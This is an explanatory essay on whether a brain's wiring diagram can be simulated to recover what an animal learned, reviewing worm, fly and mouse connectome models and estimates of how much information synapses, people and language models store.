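A simulation can fail for two reasons. The modellers may not know how a type of neuron works, such as how fast it responds or which chemicals it releases. These properties are much the same in every member of a species, so researchers could learn them from other animals. Or the mapped animal may have learned something that changed its neurons in a way the wiring diagram doesn't show. Either problem is enough to defeat the recovery claim, but only the second counts against the strict claim that everything an animal learns is in its connections and their strengths.

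### The worm

Researchers have had most of the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Haspel, Baker and colleagues wrote in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) that nobody could yet simulate its whole nervous system because measurements were missing. OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, drew on fairly solid knowledge of its muscles and the physics of its swimming, but had little information about how its neurons affect one another. Haspel and colleagues think researchers have to stimulate each neuron and measure how the others respond. Watching the worm behave or recording its ordinary brain activity is not enough, they argue, because many different combinations of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour.

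Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate one neuron at a time in the heads of 113 worms, and measured calcium, which rises when a neuron is active, in the other neurons. The experiments covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

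The researchers then simulated the responses that the wiring diagram predicts. They took the strengths of the connections from the connectome, estimated from gene expression whether each one excites or inhibits, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to respond more strongly. But across all pairs, R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

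Wrong estimates of connection strength could explain this, so the researchers fitted the strengths and signs to their measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor.

Part of the problem was that worm neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing these chemicals, and the signals matched the wiring somewhat better. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that, judging by the wiring, should not have responded. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides. Some of the signals the researchers attribute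 to neuropeptides took less than a second.

The results weaken the recovery claim but are only weak evidence about where the worm stores what it learns. A neuron's type largely determines which peptides it releases and which receptors it carries, so researchers could probably collect most of this missing information from other worms. The wiring is also largely inherited. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes the connections as stereotyped from animal to animal. Learning may still have contributed to the mismatch, since the responses varied between worms and between trials, and Randi and colleagues list plasticity among the possible reasons.

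The experiment also had limits that could make the wiring look less informative than it is. The worms were immobilised and came from a modified strain that crawls at most a fifth of the usual speed. Some of the simulation's assumptions may have been wrong. Neuropeptides may also matter less for fast signalling in a large brain, where they have further to drift.

Models of parts of the worm do better. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers a core set of neurons involved in forward and backward movement. Without stimulation, the simulated network settles into a state that favours forward movement, a bias earlier research had also found. But the model is data-driven, so its success does not show that the wiring alone would have been enough.

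### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The fruit fly's brain is hundreds of times larger than the worm's nervous system, yet a very simple simulation of it has been more successful. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated about 127,000 neurons with 50 million synapses between them. Each neuron has a voltage v that follows the equation

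dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

Here g is the recent input from other neurons, V₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and T sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and changes the input g of each neuron it connects to in proportion to the number of synapses between them. All neurons have the same threshold and timing, and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. The researchers determined whether each neuron excites or inhibits from predictions of its chemical transmitter. They took every number from existing data or models except the effect of a single synapse.

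When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. They also activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in both the simulation and real flies. The simulation predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did in real flies. It missed four other types that also made the proboscis extend.

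The model also made predictions that surprised the researchers. One group of taste neurons had seemed to attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the simulation these neurons suppressed feeding, and experiments confirmed that they do. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, one group of touch-sensitive neurons has 78 synapses onto a key cell, but the simulation correctly predicted that these neurons would not activate it strongly, apparently because they also excite cells that inhibit it.

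91% of the 164 predictions agreed with experiments. That figure overstates the model's skill, because most of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis. Always predicting "no effect" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%, compared with 95% for the model. The model was right on 84% of the remaining predictions, which are harder to guess.

The model's mistakes mostly involved neurons that inhibit others or release neuropeptides. Simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent one has no effect, whereas in a real brain inhibiting a neuron can free others from suppression. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, electrical connections between cells, the shapes of neurons and internal states such as hunger. These are gaps in knowledge about flies in general.

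One of the paper's authors has since moved to Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to map brains and run them as simulations. A company that calls a simulation like this one an uploaded fly is claiming far more than Shiu and colleagues do. They say their model describes how certain sensations lead to certain movements, "at least at a coarse level". They tested feeding and grooming, which flies largely inherit, and did not check whether the simulation retained anything the mapped fly had learned.

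The worm and fly results are also hard to compare directly. Randi's group tried to predict the size of the response in every pair of neurons, while most of the fly predictions were about whether a response would occur at all, in two circuits that biologists already understood well.

### Finding the missing properties by training

Real neurons differ from one another, and some calculations depend on those differences. To detect motion, for example, a circuit has to compare what the eye sees now with what it saw a moment ago, so some of its neurons must respond more slowly than others, and a wiring diagram does not show which ones.

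In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) found these properties by training. They built a network of 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections from maps of the fly's visual system, and fixed which neurons connect and by how many synapses. They assumed that all neurons of one type have the same resting voltage and response time, and that synapses between the same two types are equally strong. With 64 types of neuron, this left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if they had not known the wiring. They used standard deep learning methods to adjust those numbers until the network could detect motion in video clips.

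The researchers trained 50 such networks without using any recordings from flies, and compared the best ten with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to it getting darker. Together, the ten networks correctly predicted this preference for all 32 neuron types for which it was known, and the best single network did so for 30. The ten networks also correctly predicted which neurons detect the direction of motion.

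Untrained networks with the real wiring and random values for the 734 numbers still predicted well which neurons respond more to brightening and which to darkening, but they predicted poorly which direction of motion a neuron responds to. Trained networks predicted activity poorly when they had only the average connections between neuron types, without the connections of individual neurons.

It is still unclear which features of the wiring matter. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test that compares this network with scrambled versions that have the same number of neurons, connections and trainable parameters. In the stricter version of the test, each neuron also keeps the same number of connections, and only its partners change. If a network scrambled in this way did just as well, the benefit would come more from how many connections each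 neuron has than from which neurons it connects to.

The method works because biologists know what the visual system is for, so they know what task to train the network on. Nobody has a comparable task for a piece of cortex that holds a person's memories. The method also gives all neurons of a type the same properties, so researchers could not use it to detect that one neuron had learned to fire more easily than others of its type.

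### One wiring diagram, many possible behaviours

Neurons' own properties matter so much because they can change what a circuit does even when its connections stay the same. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each passes on a fixed multiple of the signal it receives. If the multiple is 0.9, a signal passed on ten times shrinks to about a third of its original size and soon disappears. If the multiple is 1.1, the signal grows to about 2.6 times its original size.

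Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem in larger networks. They used one artificial network, the teacher, as a stand-in for a brain. A second network, the student, had the same connections but started with different neuronal properties, such as each unit's threshold and how steeply it responds to input. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

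The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that a connectome often doesn't determine how a network behaves, even when the network performs a specific task. But adding recordings from a small subset of neurons can make it possible to predict the activity of the rest. This worked in networks based on two real circuits, one that controls movement in fly larvae and one that tracks which way an adult fly is facing. Without the connectome, the same recordings were not enough for a model to predict the unrecorded neurons.

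The number of neurons that researchers have to record depends on how many independent patterns the network's activity combines, called its dimensionality, and not on the network's size. A circuit that only tracks direction has few such patterns. A human cortex presumably has far more, so researchers may need to record many more neurons, though still a fraction of the total. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most informative.

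So a connectome contains a lot of information about activity, but using it often requires recordings to fill in unknown properties of the neurons. Recordings from other animals would do if neurons of a type all behave alike. But if learning has changed individual neurons, the recordings have to come from the same animal while it is alive, so they can't be made from a preserved brain.

Lappalainen's networks seem to have escaped this problem partly because of two features of the fly's visual system. Its many neurons belong to few types, and each connects to only a small proportion of the others. Lappalainen and colleagues found that such sparse connections make predictions from wiring more likely to succeed. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* suggests another reason for optimism. It used the wiring to model the whole fly brain and found that activity is best described by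 small groups of neurons, with each group having little effect on the others. If experiments confirm this, researchers could measure the groups separately.

### Models of the mouse cortex

Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses, so models of the mouse are much less complete. The best-known map, from the MICrONS project, covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and includes activity recordings from many of the same neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) describes artificial networks whose initial connection strengths and layout reflect this map. These networks did better on decision-making tasks than networks without such constraints, which suggests that cortical wiring is a good starting point for learning. This doesn't show that the networks recovered what the mouse knew, because they were then trained on new tasks.

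Another approach uses general facts about the cortex instead of a wiring diagram. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2025) fitted networks to recordings from mice. Some added biological features, including separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved predictions of what happens when researchers switch neurons on or off with light. Predicting these effects is a better test than fit alone, because a model can match ordinary activity and still get them wrong.

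Even with better maps of the cortex, simulations will still need other data. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) argue in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that realistic models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available information about connections. They used known facts about brain activity to narrow down the possible connections.

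### Byrnes's doubts about copying without understanding

Some people hope to copy a brain without first working out how it functions. They would measure how each type of neuron turns inputs into outputs, map the connections, and run the result on a computer. Byrnes associates this approach with the economist Robin Hanson and a researcher known as davidad, but doubts it would work because even small, accessible circuits have taken decades to simulate from the bottom up.

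One of his examples is the release of milk during breastfeeding. Every few minutes, neurons in the hypothalamus fire together and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. This pattern is simple to describe and the cells are unusually easy to study, but researchers needed decades to build a model of individual neurons that reproduced it. In the 2008 model that worked, neurons release oxytocin and another chemical from their dendrites, which textbooks describe as the parts that receive signals.

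Another example is animals' ability to link a taste with sickness that comes hours later. A new taste triggers two chemical changes in the cortex, one lasting about three hours and the other about eight. Someone who measured these neurons assuming that only the last few seconds matter might find the data impossible to interpret. Byrnes also points to junctions in the thalamus that join three neurons instead of two, and to receptors that can alter almost anything about a cell over almost any length of time.

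He argues from these cases that copying a brain without understanding it would be hard in practice. The researchers who modelled the oxytocin neurons knew what the result should look like, so they could keep revising the model until it matched. Someone who does not understand the brain they are copying does not know what each circuit is supposed to do. If the simulation fails, they cannot tell which of the many things they left out caused the failure, or whether they measured the right kind of thing.

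Most of these examples concern how types of cell work, so they don't count against the strict claim. Byrnes's example of information stored in the cell nucleus is different. He thinks Gershman, Glanzman and Gallistel go much too far in arguing for such storage, but also that leaving it out could spoil a simulation.

These views are consistent because a setting can hold little information and still matter a lot. Adding one number per neuron to a list of all the synaptic strengths would make the list only about 0.1% longer. Yet in the two-neuron example, changing such a number from 0.9 to 1.1 makes a signal grow instead of dying away. If learning sets numbers like this in individual neurons, a copy made only from connections could fail even if the moderate claim is true.

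Shiu's results suggest that how often this would happen depends on the circuit. The simulation gave every neuron in the fly brain the same threshold, which must have introduced many errors, yet it still got most of the feeding and grooming predictions right. But circuits for inherited behaviour may be especially robust, and nobody has tested whether a stored memory would tolerate such errors.

### Inferring a neuron's properties from its type and shape

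People more hopeful about simulation reply that nobody needs to measure every neuron separately. RNA sequencing of the mouse brain has revealed only a few thousand cell types, so researchers could study each type once and then recognise its members on a map by their shape and connections.

Several fly studies support part of this reply. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes software that converts the shapes of neurons into the electrical properties a simulation needs, and uses it to build a network of 20,089 neurons. Lappalainen's networks show that a model can predict real activity when its neurons are assigned properties by type. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used wiring alone to predict that six types of fly neuron help detect the orientation of shapes, though experiments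 have yet to test this.

The idea may also explain why the worm has been so difficult to simulate. In Lappalainen's network, each type has about 700 neurons on average, so one set of properties covers many cells. A type of worm neuron typically has just two members, one on each side of the body, so studying every type means studying nearly every neuron. If this explanation is right, the failure to simulate the worm's 302 neurons does not show that a larger brain is proportionally harder. Davidad, who worked on simulating the worm, is still hopeful about simulating human brains. Byrnes agrees that a human might be easier in some ways.

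He disagrees about how many types of component there are and how strange they are. He thinks the brain may have about as many types as it has functional circuits, so characterising them all would take as much work as understanding the circuits. The results would also be harder to check, because a researcher who does not know what a component is for cannot tell which of its properties matter.

Inferring a neuron's properties from its type has a more basic limit. It gives the properties typical of that type, but two neurons of the same type may differ because of what one animal experienced. To recover that difference, researchers would need a visible trace of it, such as a change in the number of ion channels. Newer methods may reveal such traces. Expansion microscopy swells tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and researchers can combine it with labels for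 particular proteins. But a map with those labels contains more than a connectome, so if it succeeded where a connectome failed, that would not support the claim that learned content can be recovered from a connectome alone.

### Reading a memory from a map

All the simulations above reproduce what a typical animal does. The hardest part of the recovery claim is using one animal's map to determine what that animal learned. Kenneth Hayworth, a connectomics researcher who runs the group Aspirational Neuroscience, has announced a $100,000 prize for the first team to decode a "nontrivial" memory or learned function from a static connectome. On the podcast Brain Inspired, he said neuroscientists are very divided over whether anyone can do this.

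The closest result he described comes from Anthony Zador's laboratory. Researchers trained some mice to lick left when they heard a high tone, and others to lick left when they heard a low one. The researchers could then tell which rule each mouse had learned by measuring the strength of synapses between the auditory cortex and the striatum, a region that helps select actions.

This supports the view that learning is stored in connections, because the researchers could tell something about the individual animal's experience from its synapses. But the task, which Hayworth himself calls trivial, was only to choose between two possible answers, so they read a single bit. They also knew in advance what the mice had been taught and where in the brain to look.

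Other neuroscientists in the same episode suggested harder tests. Anton Arkhipov, who models the mouse cortex at the Allen Institute, proposed identifying images that a mouse had seen before, and said that doing better than chance would be a good start. A Princeton researcher wanted a test that went beyond memories in which a stronger synapse simply means more fear. Konrad Kording, one of Haspel's co-authors, pointed out that indirect clues could make decoding too easy, just as he can tell a swimmer from a dancer by their muscles without reading a memory.

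Progress since then has not settled the question. In *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), five experts discuss whether this is possible and what the obstacles are.

Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the fly vision model with Lappalainen, said that researchers will need maps from several animals with different experiences. With only one map, they have no comparison to show which details come from learning. Having several maps could also help to separate the two reasons why simulations fail. Researchers could train two groups of flies on different lessons, map their brains, and simulate every brain using the same properties for all neurons of a given type. If each simulation reproduced what its own fly had learned, the connections would be enough to store it. If the simulations worked only after researchers added measurements of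 individual neurons, and those measurements differed between the two groups, some of what the flies had learned would lie outside the connectome.

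## How much information a person stores in a lifetime

Reading a memory from a connectome is hard partly because the synapses could store far more information than the animal learned. A human brain's synapses could hold several hundred trillion bits, but memory tests suggest an adult has retained only about a billion bits from experience. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

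People who compare brains with AI often confuse how much a brain can store, how much it does store, and how much information it receives through the senses. The table gives a rough figure for each. Lifetime totals assume 30 years of 16-hour waking days, or about 630 million seconds.

| Quantity | Calculation | Rough total |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory input | Bits entering the brain per second × waking seconds | 6 × 10¹⁶ bits |
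| Storage capacity | Number of synapses × bits each could hold | 5 × 10¹⁴ bits |
| Stored content | Bits retained per second, in memory tests × waking seconds | 10⁹ bits |

### How many strengths a synapse can have

The number of bits a synapse can hold depends on how precisely the brain can set its strength. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to estimate this precision. An axon sometimes forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same signals and belong to the same neuron, so learning should make them equally strong. Any difference in their strength shows how imprecisely the brain sets it.

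The researchers used an electron microscope to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, about six thousandths of a millimetre across. They found ten pairs of synapses in which the same axon connected twice to the same dendrite, and seven more pairs in tissue from two other rats. They used the volume of the spine head as a measure of each synapse's strength. The two heads in a pair were nearly identical in volume, with a typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. When an axon formed synapses on two different dendrites, the figure was 0.39, and those spines were no more alike than spines chosen at random.

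The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To count the distinguishable sizes in that range, Bartol and colleagues required that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. With a variation of 0.083, each size then has to be about 17% larger than the one below it, so the number of sizes is

N = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

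A choice among 26 sizes encodes about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the result hardly depends on the threshold.

Bartol and colleagues describe 26 states as a minimum, because errors in measuring the spines would make the pairs look less alike than they are. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017), however, cites the study for the claim that synapses have at most 26 states. A more serious limitation is that the estimate comes from 17 pairs in one part of the rat hippocampus.

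Later measurements showed that the figure varies between regions. In 2018 Cailey Bromer and colleagues applied the method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the rat hippocampus, and found only 2.7 bits per synapse. This rose to 3.7 bits after they induced LTP, the lasting strengthening that follows rapid signals. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues reanalysed the original region with a method that also accounts for how often each size occurs. They counted 24 sizes and estimated the information at 4.1 to 4.6 bits.

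The total of 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits for the whole brain, or about 59 terabytes, assumes that each of its 10¹⁴ synapses stores 4.7 bits, the original estimate. Bartol and colleagues did not calculate a total for the whole brain, but others have. *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence* (2015) gives 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits and calls the figure per synapse optimistic. If every synapse stored only as much as those in the dentate gyrus, the total would fall to 2.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the total would be ten times larger.

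The choice of which neurons to connect can also store information, which *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* counts separately from the information in synaptic strength. A new synapse that could have formed on any of 1,000 neurons stores about 10 bits by forming on one of them. If learning had chosen the position of every synapse from that many options, the brain's capacity would roughly triple.

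### What a network can retrieve

Someone with a perfect map of a brain could read 4.7 bits from every synapse, but the brain itself has to retrieve a memory by sending signals through synapses, many of which also serve other memories. *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval* says it is widely believed, though not proved, that networks that recall a whole memory from part of it can store at most a fraction of a bit per synapse.

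A 1988 model by Eric Baum, John Moody and Frank Wilczek shows where the rest of the capacity goes. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, illustrate it with a network that remembers people. Each person has 50 properties, such as a name, and each property has 20 possible values. Specifying one of 20 values takes about 4.3 bits, so describing one person takes about 216 bits.

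The network has 1,000 input neurons, one for each value of each property, so each person activates 50 of them. To store a person, the network assigns an unused neuron and strengthens its synapses from those 50 inputs, leaving its other 950 incoming synapses weak. The neuron's 1,000 outgoing synapses follow the same pattern. The network therefore uses 2,000 synapses to store 216 bits, or about 0.1 bit per synapse. At 4.7 bits each, those synapses could have stored 9,400 bits.

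In return, the network can recall a person from only some of their properties. If the network receives a quarter of them, the memory neuron still gets about five times as much input as it would from a typical stranger. A threshold between the two levels lets the neuron respond to the right person and ignore nearly everyone else. It would also still work after losing several synapses.

If the whole brain worked at 0.1 bit per synapse, it could retrieve about 10¹³ bits. Collins and Jin estimate about 10¹⁵ bits. They start from 5 to 10 bits per synapse and divide by ten to allow for redundancy, so their total requires at least 10¹⁵ synapses.

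New memories can also damage old ones. In models from the 1980s, synaptic strengths could grow without limit, and storing a new memory added noise but left the signal from earlier ones intact. The ratio of signal to noise fell as √(N/t), where N is the number of synapses and t the number of memories stored since. The number of new memories the network could store before an old one became irretrievable was therefore proportional to N. But real synapses cannot grow forever, and according to *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory*, the signal from an old memory fades very quickly once a model includes reasonable limits on synaptic strength.

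### Landauer's estimate of what people remember

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information a person stores, using several methods that didn't involve counting synapses. All of them gave totals around 10⁹ bits. For some, he used the rates at which people add information to long-term memory and lose it. For others, he calculated how much information people must have stored to perform as well as they do on memory tasks.

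Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains how Landauer measured the rate at which people take in information. Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music or nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took tests that could detect even a vague memory, such as multiple-choice questions. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never encountered the material, to show how many answers an intelligent person could guess. The difference in scores between the two groups measured how much the people who had encountered the material retained.

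For example, learning which of four equally likely answers is correct gives a person 2 bits. Landauer added up the information people retained and divided it by the time they had spent on the material. The rate was close to 2 bits per second for words, pictures and music. At that rate, a person would retain about 1.3 × 10⁹ bits in 630 million waking seconds.

A second method used people's ability to recognise pictures they had seen before. Landauer imagined that the brain stores each picture as a random code, so a new picture can seem familiar if its code happens to match a stored one. If someone has stored 1,000 pictures as 14-bit codes, of which there are 16,384, a new picture has about a 6% chance of a false match. Longer codes would make false matches rarer, so people's actual error rate shows roughly how long the codes must be. Landauer's estimates ranged from 10 to 14 bits per picture,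 and a later experiment with many more pictures gave a result within this range.

These calculations contain errors in both directions. People in experiments pay attention to the material, so applying the same rate to every waking second probably gives too high a total. Forgetting reduces the total further, and a test after a few days cannot show how much will remain after decades. The tests measured facts and impressions but not skills, which would add to the total. Merkle thinks the estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

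Later writers have sometimes misreported Landauer's estimate. Knight (2025), in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, attributes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits to him, which is at least 10,000 times too high. That range is close to common estimates of the number of synapses, so Knight may have confused how much a brain can store with how much a person remembers. Landauer distinguished the two when he answered a critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

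### What a speaker knows about a language

Language allows a more detailed check, because linguists can list much of what a speaker has to learn. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how many bits it takes to specify an average English speaker's knowledge of the language in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. They defined the information learned as the speaker's uncertainty before learning minus the uncertainty remaining afterwards. A child who considers 1,024 meanings equally likely and learns which one is right gains 10 bits.

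| Part of the language | Calculation | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds × 15 bits | 750 bits |
| Forms of words | 40,000 words × 10 bits | 400,000 bits |
| Meanings of words | 40,000 words × 300 bits | 12,000,000 bits |
| Frequency of words | 40,000 words × 2 bits | 80,000 bits |
| Grammar | Choosing the correct rules | about 700 bits |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. A child has to retain about 1,900 bits a day to learn this in 18 years.

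Mollica and Piantadosi used people's behaviour to estimate how much information they store. For word frequency, they asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of the answers were right. People would do about this well if they sorted words into four levels of frequency and had to guess between words in the same level. Recording which of the four levels a word belongs to takes 2 bits.

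Meanings make up almost the whole total, and they are also the least certain part. The researchers treated a word's meaning as a small region in a space of possible meanings. Learning the word narrows the possibilities from a region of width R to one of width r, which is worth

(n/2) log₂(R/r)

bits in a space of n dimensions. Using distances in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, they estimated about 1 bit per dimension. The figure of 300 dimensions came from earlier research on word meanings. With 500 dimensions and 2 bits for each, language as a whole would take 41 million bits. If children are instead born with every concept and only have to match each one to a word, the total falls to about 800,000.

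Even the upper estimate is 4% of Landauer's billion bits. The two estimates are compatible because Mollica and Piantadosi count only knowledge of the language. They count enough information to distinguish an accordion from other things, but not what a particular person knows about accordions or remembers about hearing one.

### Ten bits per second

Another approach is to measure how quickly people can turn information into actions. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that the rate is about 10 bits per second for many tasks. A fast typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about 1 bit because a reader can often guess the next letter from the text so far.

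At 10 bits per second, 630 million waking seconds come to about 6 × 10⁹ bits. This total measures behaviour rather than memory, because a typist may copy out a page and remember hardly any of it, and the brain may also learn from signals that do not affect deliberate action. The rate still gives a rough idea of how much a person could store through deliberate study if they never forgot anything.

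Expert memorisers do not greatly exceed it. *One Minute Every Moment* describes how the memory athlete Andrea Muzii learned a 630-digit number in five minutes, which is about 2,000 bits, or 7 bits per second. An experiment by Pierce and a colleague found a higher rate for behaviour, 40 to 50 bits per second, when people read words as fast as they could. Even this rate would amount to only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits in 30 years, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated storage capacity.

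### What comes in through the senses

Most sensory information reaches the brain through the eyes. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres, and if each fibre carries 100 bits each second, the nerve carries 10⁸ bits per second. Over 630 million waking seconds, that is about 6 × 10¹⁶ bits, or more than 100 times the brain's storage capacity.

The total depends heavily on where the counting starts. Zheng and Meister start with the light-sensitive cells in the eye and get about 10⁹ bits per second. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that all the signals conducted inside the brain during a lifetime carry 10²⁰ bits.

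None of these figures measures how much a person learns, since most of the input is redundant. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to look alike, and the scene changes little from one moment to the next. Video compression relies on this, and Knight calculates that it reduces a frame of high-definition video from about 50 million bits to about 267,000, with no difference that most viewers would notice. Much of the remaining detail, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, is not useful later. At 10⁸ bits per second, an hour looking at a blank wall counts as 3.6 × 10¹¹ bits of input, hundreds of times Landauer's total for a lifetime.

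Knight nevertheless derives a storage requirement from sensory input. He estimates that it takes 200,000 bits to specify what a person senses at one moment. He argues that a conscious experience depends on earlier ones, so specifying it also requires the information from every earlier moment. Over a lifetime, this comes to more than the brain can hold, so he concludes that the brain cannot be a digital computer.

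The argument fails because something can depend on its whole history without recording it. A running average depends on every number that has gone into it, but it is a single number. The rat's fight counter is another example. A person can likewise be surprised to taste red wine after white without storing every detail of the evening.

### Why people store so much less than their synapses could hold

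A capacity of 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits is about 470,000 times a content of 10⁹ bits. Using Zheng and Meister's rate to calculate content reduces the ratio to about 75,000. There are several possible explanations for this gap, and more than one is probably true.

The best-supported explanation is that a network needs many synapses to make a small amount of information easy to retrieve. In the model of memory for people, this accounts for a factor of almost 50. The evidence is mathematical, and nobody has measured how many retrievable bits a synapse in a human brain contributes. But any brain that recalls memories from fragments needs more synapses than it would need just to store the information.

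Synapses are also unreliable, so the brain may need to spread each memory over more of them than recall alone requires. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites daily spine turnover in rodents of up to 15% in sensory cortex and 5% in motor cortex. If every spine had a 5% chance of disappearing each day, half would be gone within two weeks. Many spines last much longer, but their strengths still drift. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* explains that random changes in the number of receptors can erase the information in a synapse unless the cell spends energy to preserve it.

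Reading a synapse is also unreliable, because synapses often fail to release glutamate when a signal arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that releases it 10% of the time and receives one signal per second would need about 22 minutes of averaging to reach the precision they measured. A person recalling a name cannot wait that long, so the brain has to combine signals from many synapses. These findings show why redundancy would be useful, but they don't measure how much the brain has.

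Redundancy also means that many different sets of strengths could hold the same knowledge. Bernstein and Yue (2021), in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, give a formula for this in artificial networks. If a network has N possible settings of its weights and K of them fit the training data, then fitting the data requires only

log₂ N − log₂ K

bits. For example, a network with 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings might seem to hold 100 bits. But if 2⁸⁰ of those settings fit the data equally well, training only had to supply 20. Counting weights or synapses gives the first term and ignores the second.

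Skills and perception must account for some of the gap, because recall tests largely miss them. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure what people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle. The 750 bits for speech sounds in Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate cover which sounds a speaker distinguishes, but not how the brain picks those sounds out in a noisy room.

It is much less clear that skills could fill the whole gap. To use 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits in 30 years, a person would have to retain about 750,000 bits every waking second. The senses supply that much, but the rate is hundreds of thousands of times what Landauer found. Artificial networks suggest that some perceptual skills take fairly few bits. A standard image classifier with 25 million parameters can sort photographs into a thousand categories. At 16 bits per parameter, its file takes 4 × 10⁸ bits, less than Landauer's estimate for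 a person. Human vision does far more than this, so the comparison doesn't limit how many bits a person's skills could contain, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

The brain may also have capacity that it never uses. Collins and Jin cite estimates that there may be as many as 30 neurons that stay silent in recordings for every one that is reported. Some could be spare neurons available for new memories, but Collins and Jin think that many respond only to something rare, such as one particular person, and that experimenters have not shown the right picture. Silent neurons are therefore only weak evidence of unused capacity. Some synapses may also have settings that did not come from experience, which would be another reason that capacity exceeds learned content.

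Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than they need for storage. The model that remembers people fits this idea, since it uses its extra synapses to recall a person from different fragments. But Landauer's estimates of how much people remember do not test the idea.

### The same quantities for a language model

Capacity is easier to measure in language models, because researchers can control exactly what a model learns. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the information a model held rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from about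 3.5 to 3.8.

Facts seem to take up more room than random strings. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on invented biographies and tested whether they could answer questions about them. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times. A language model's capacity therefore depends on its size, how it has to use the information, and how often that information appeared in training.

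Mistral Large 4, released in 2026, has 1.05 trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it could hold about 3.8 × 10¹² bits, and at 2 bits each, about 2.1 × 10¹². Both totals assume that these bits-per-parameter figures apply at this size, but the largest models Morris and colleagues trained had about 1.5 billion parameters.

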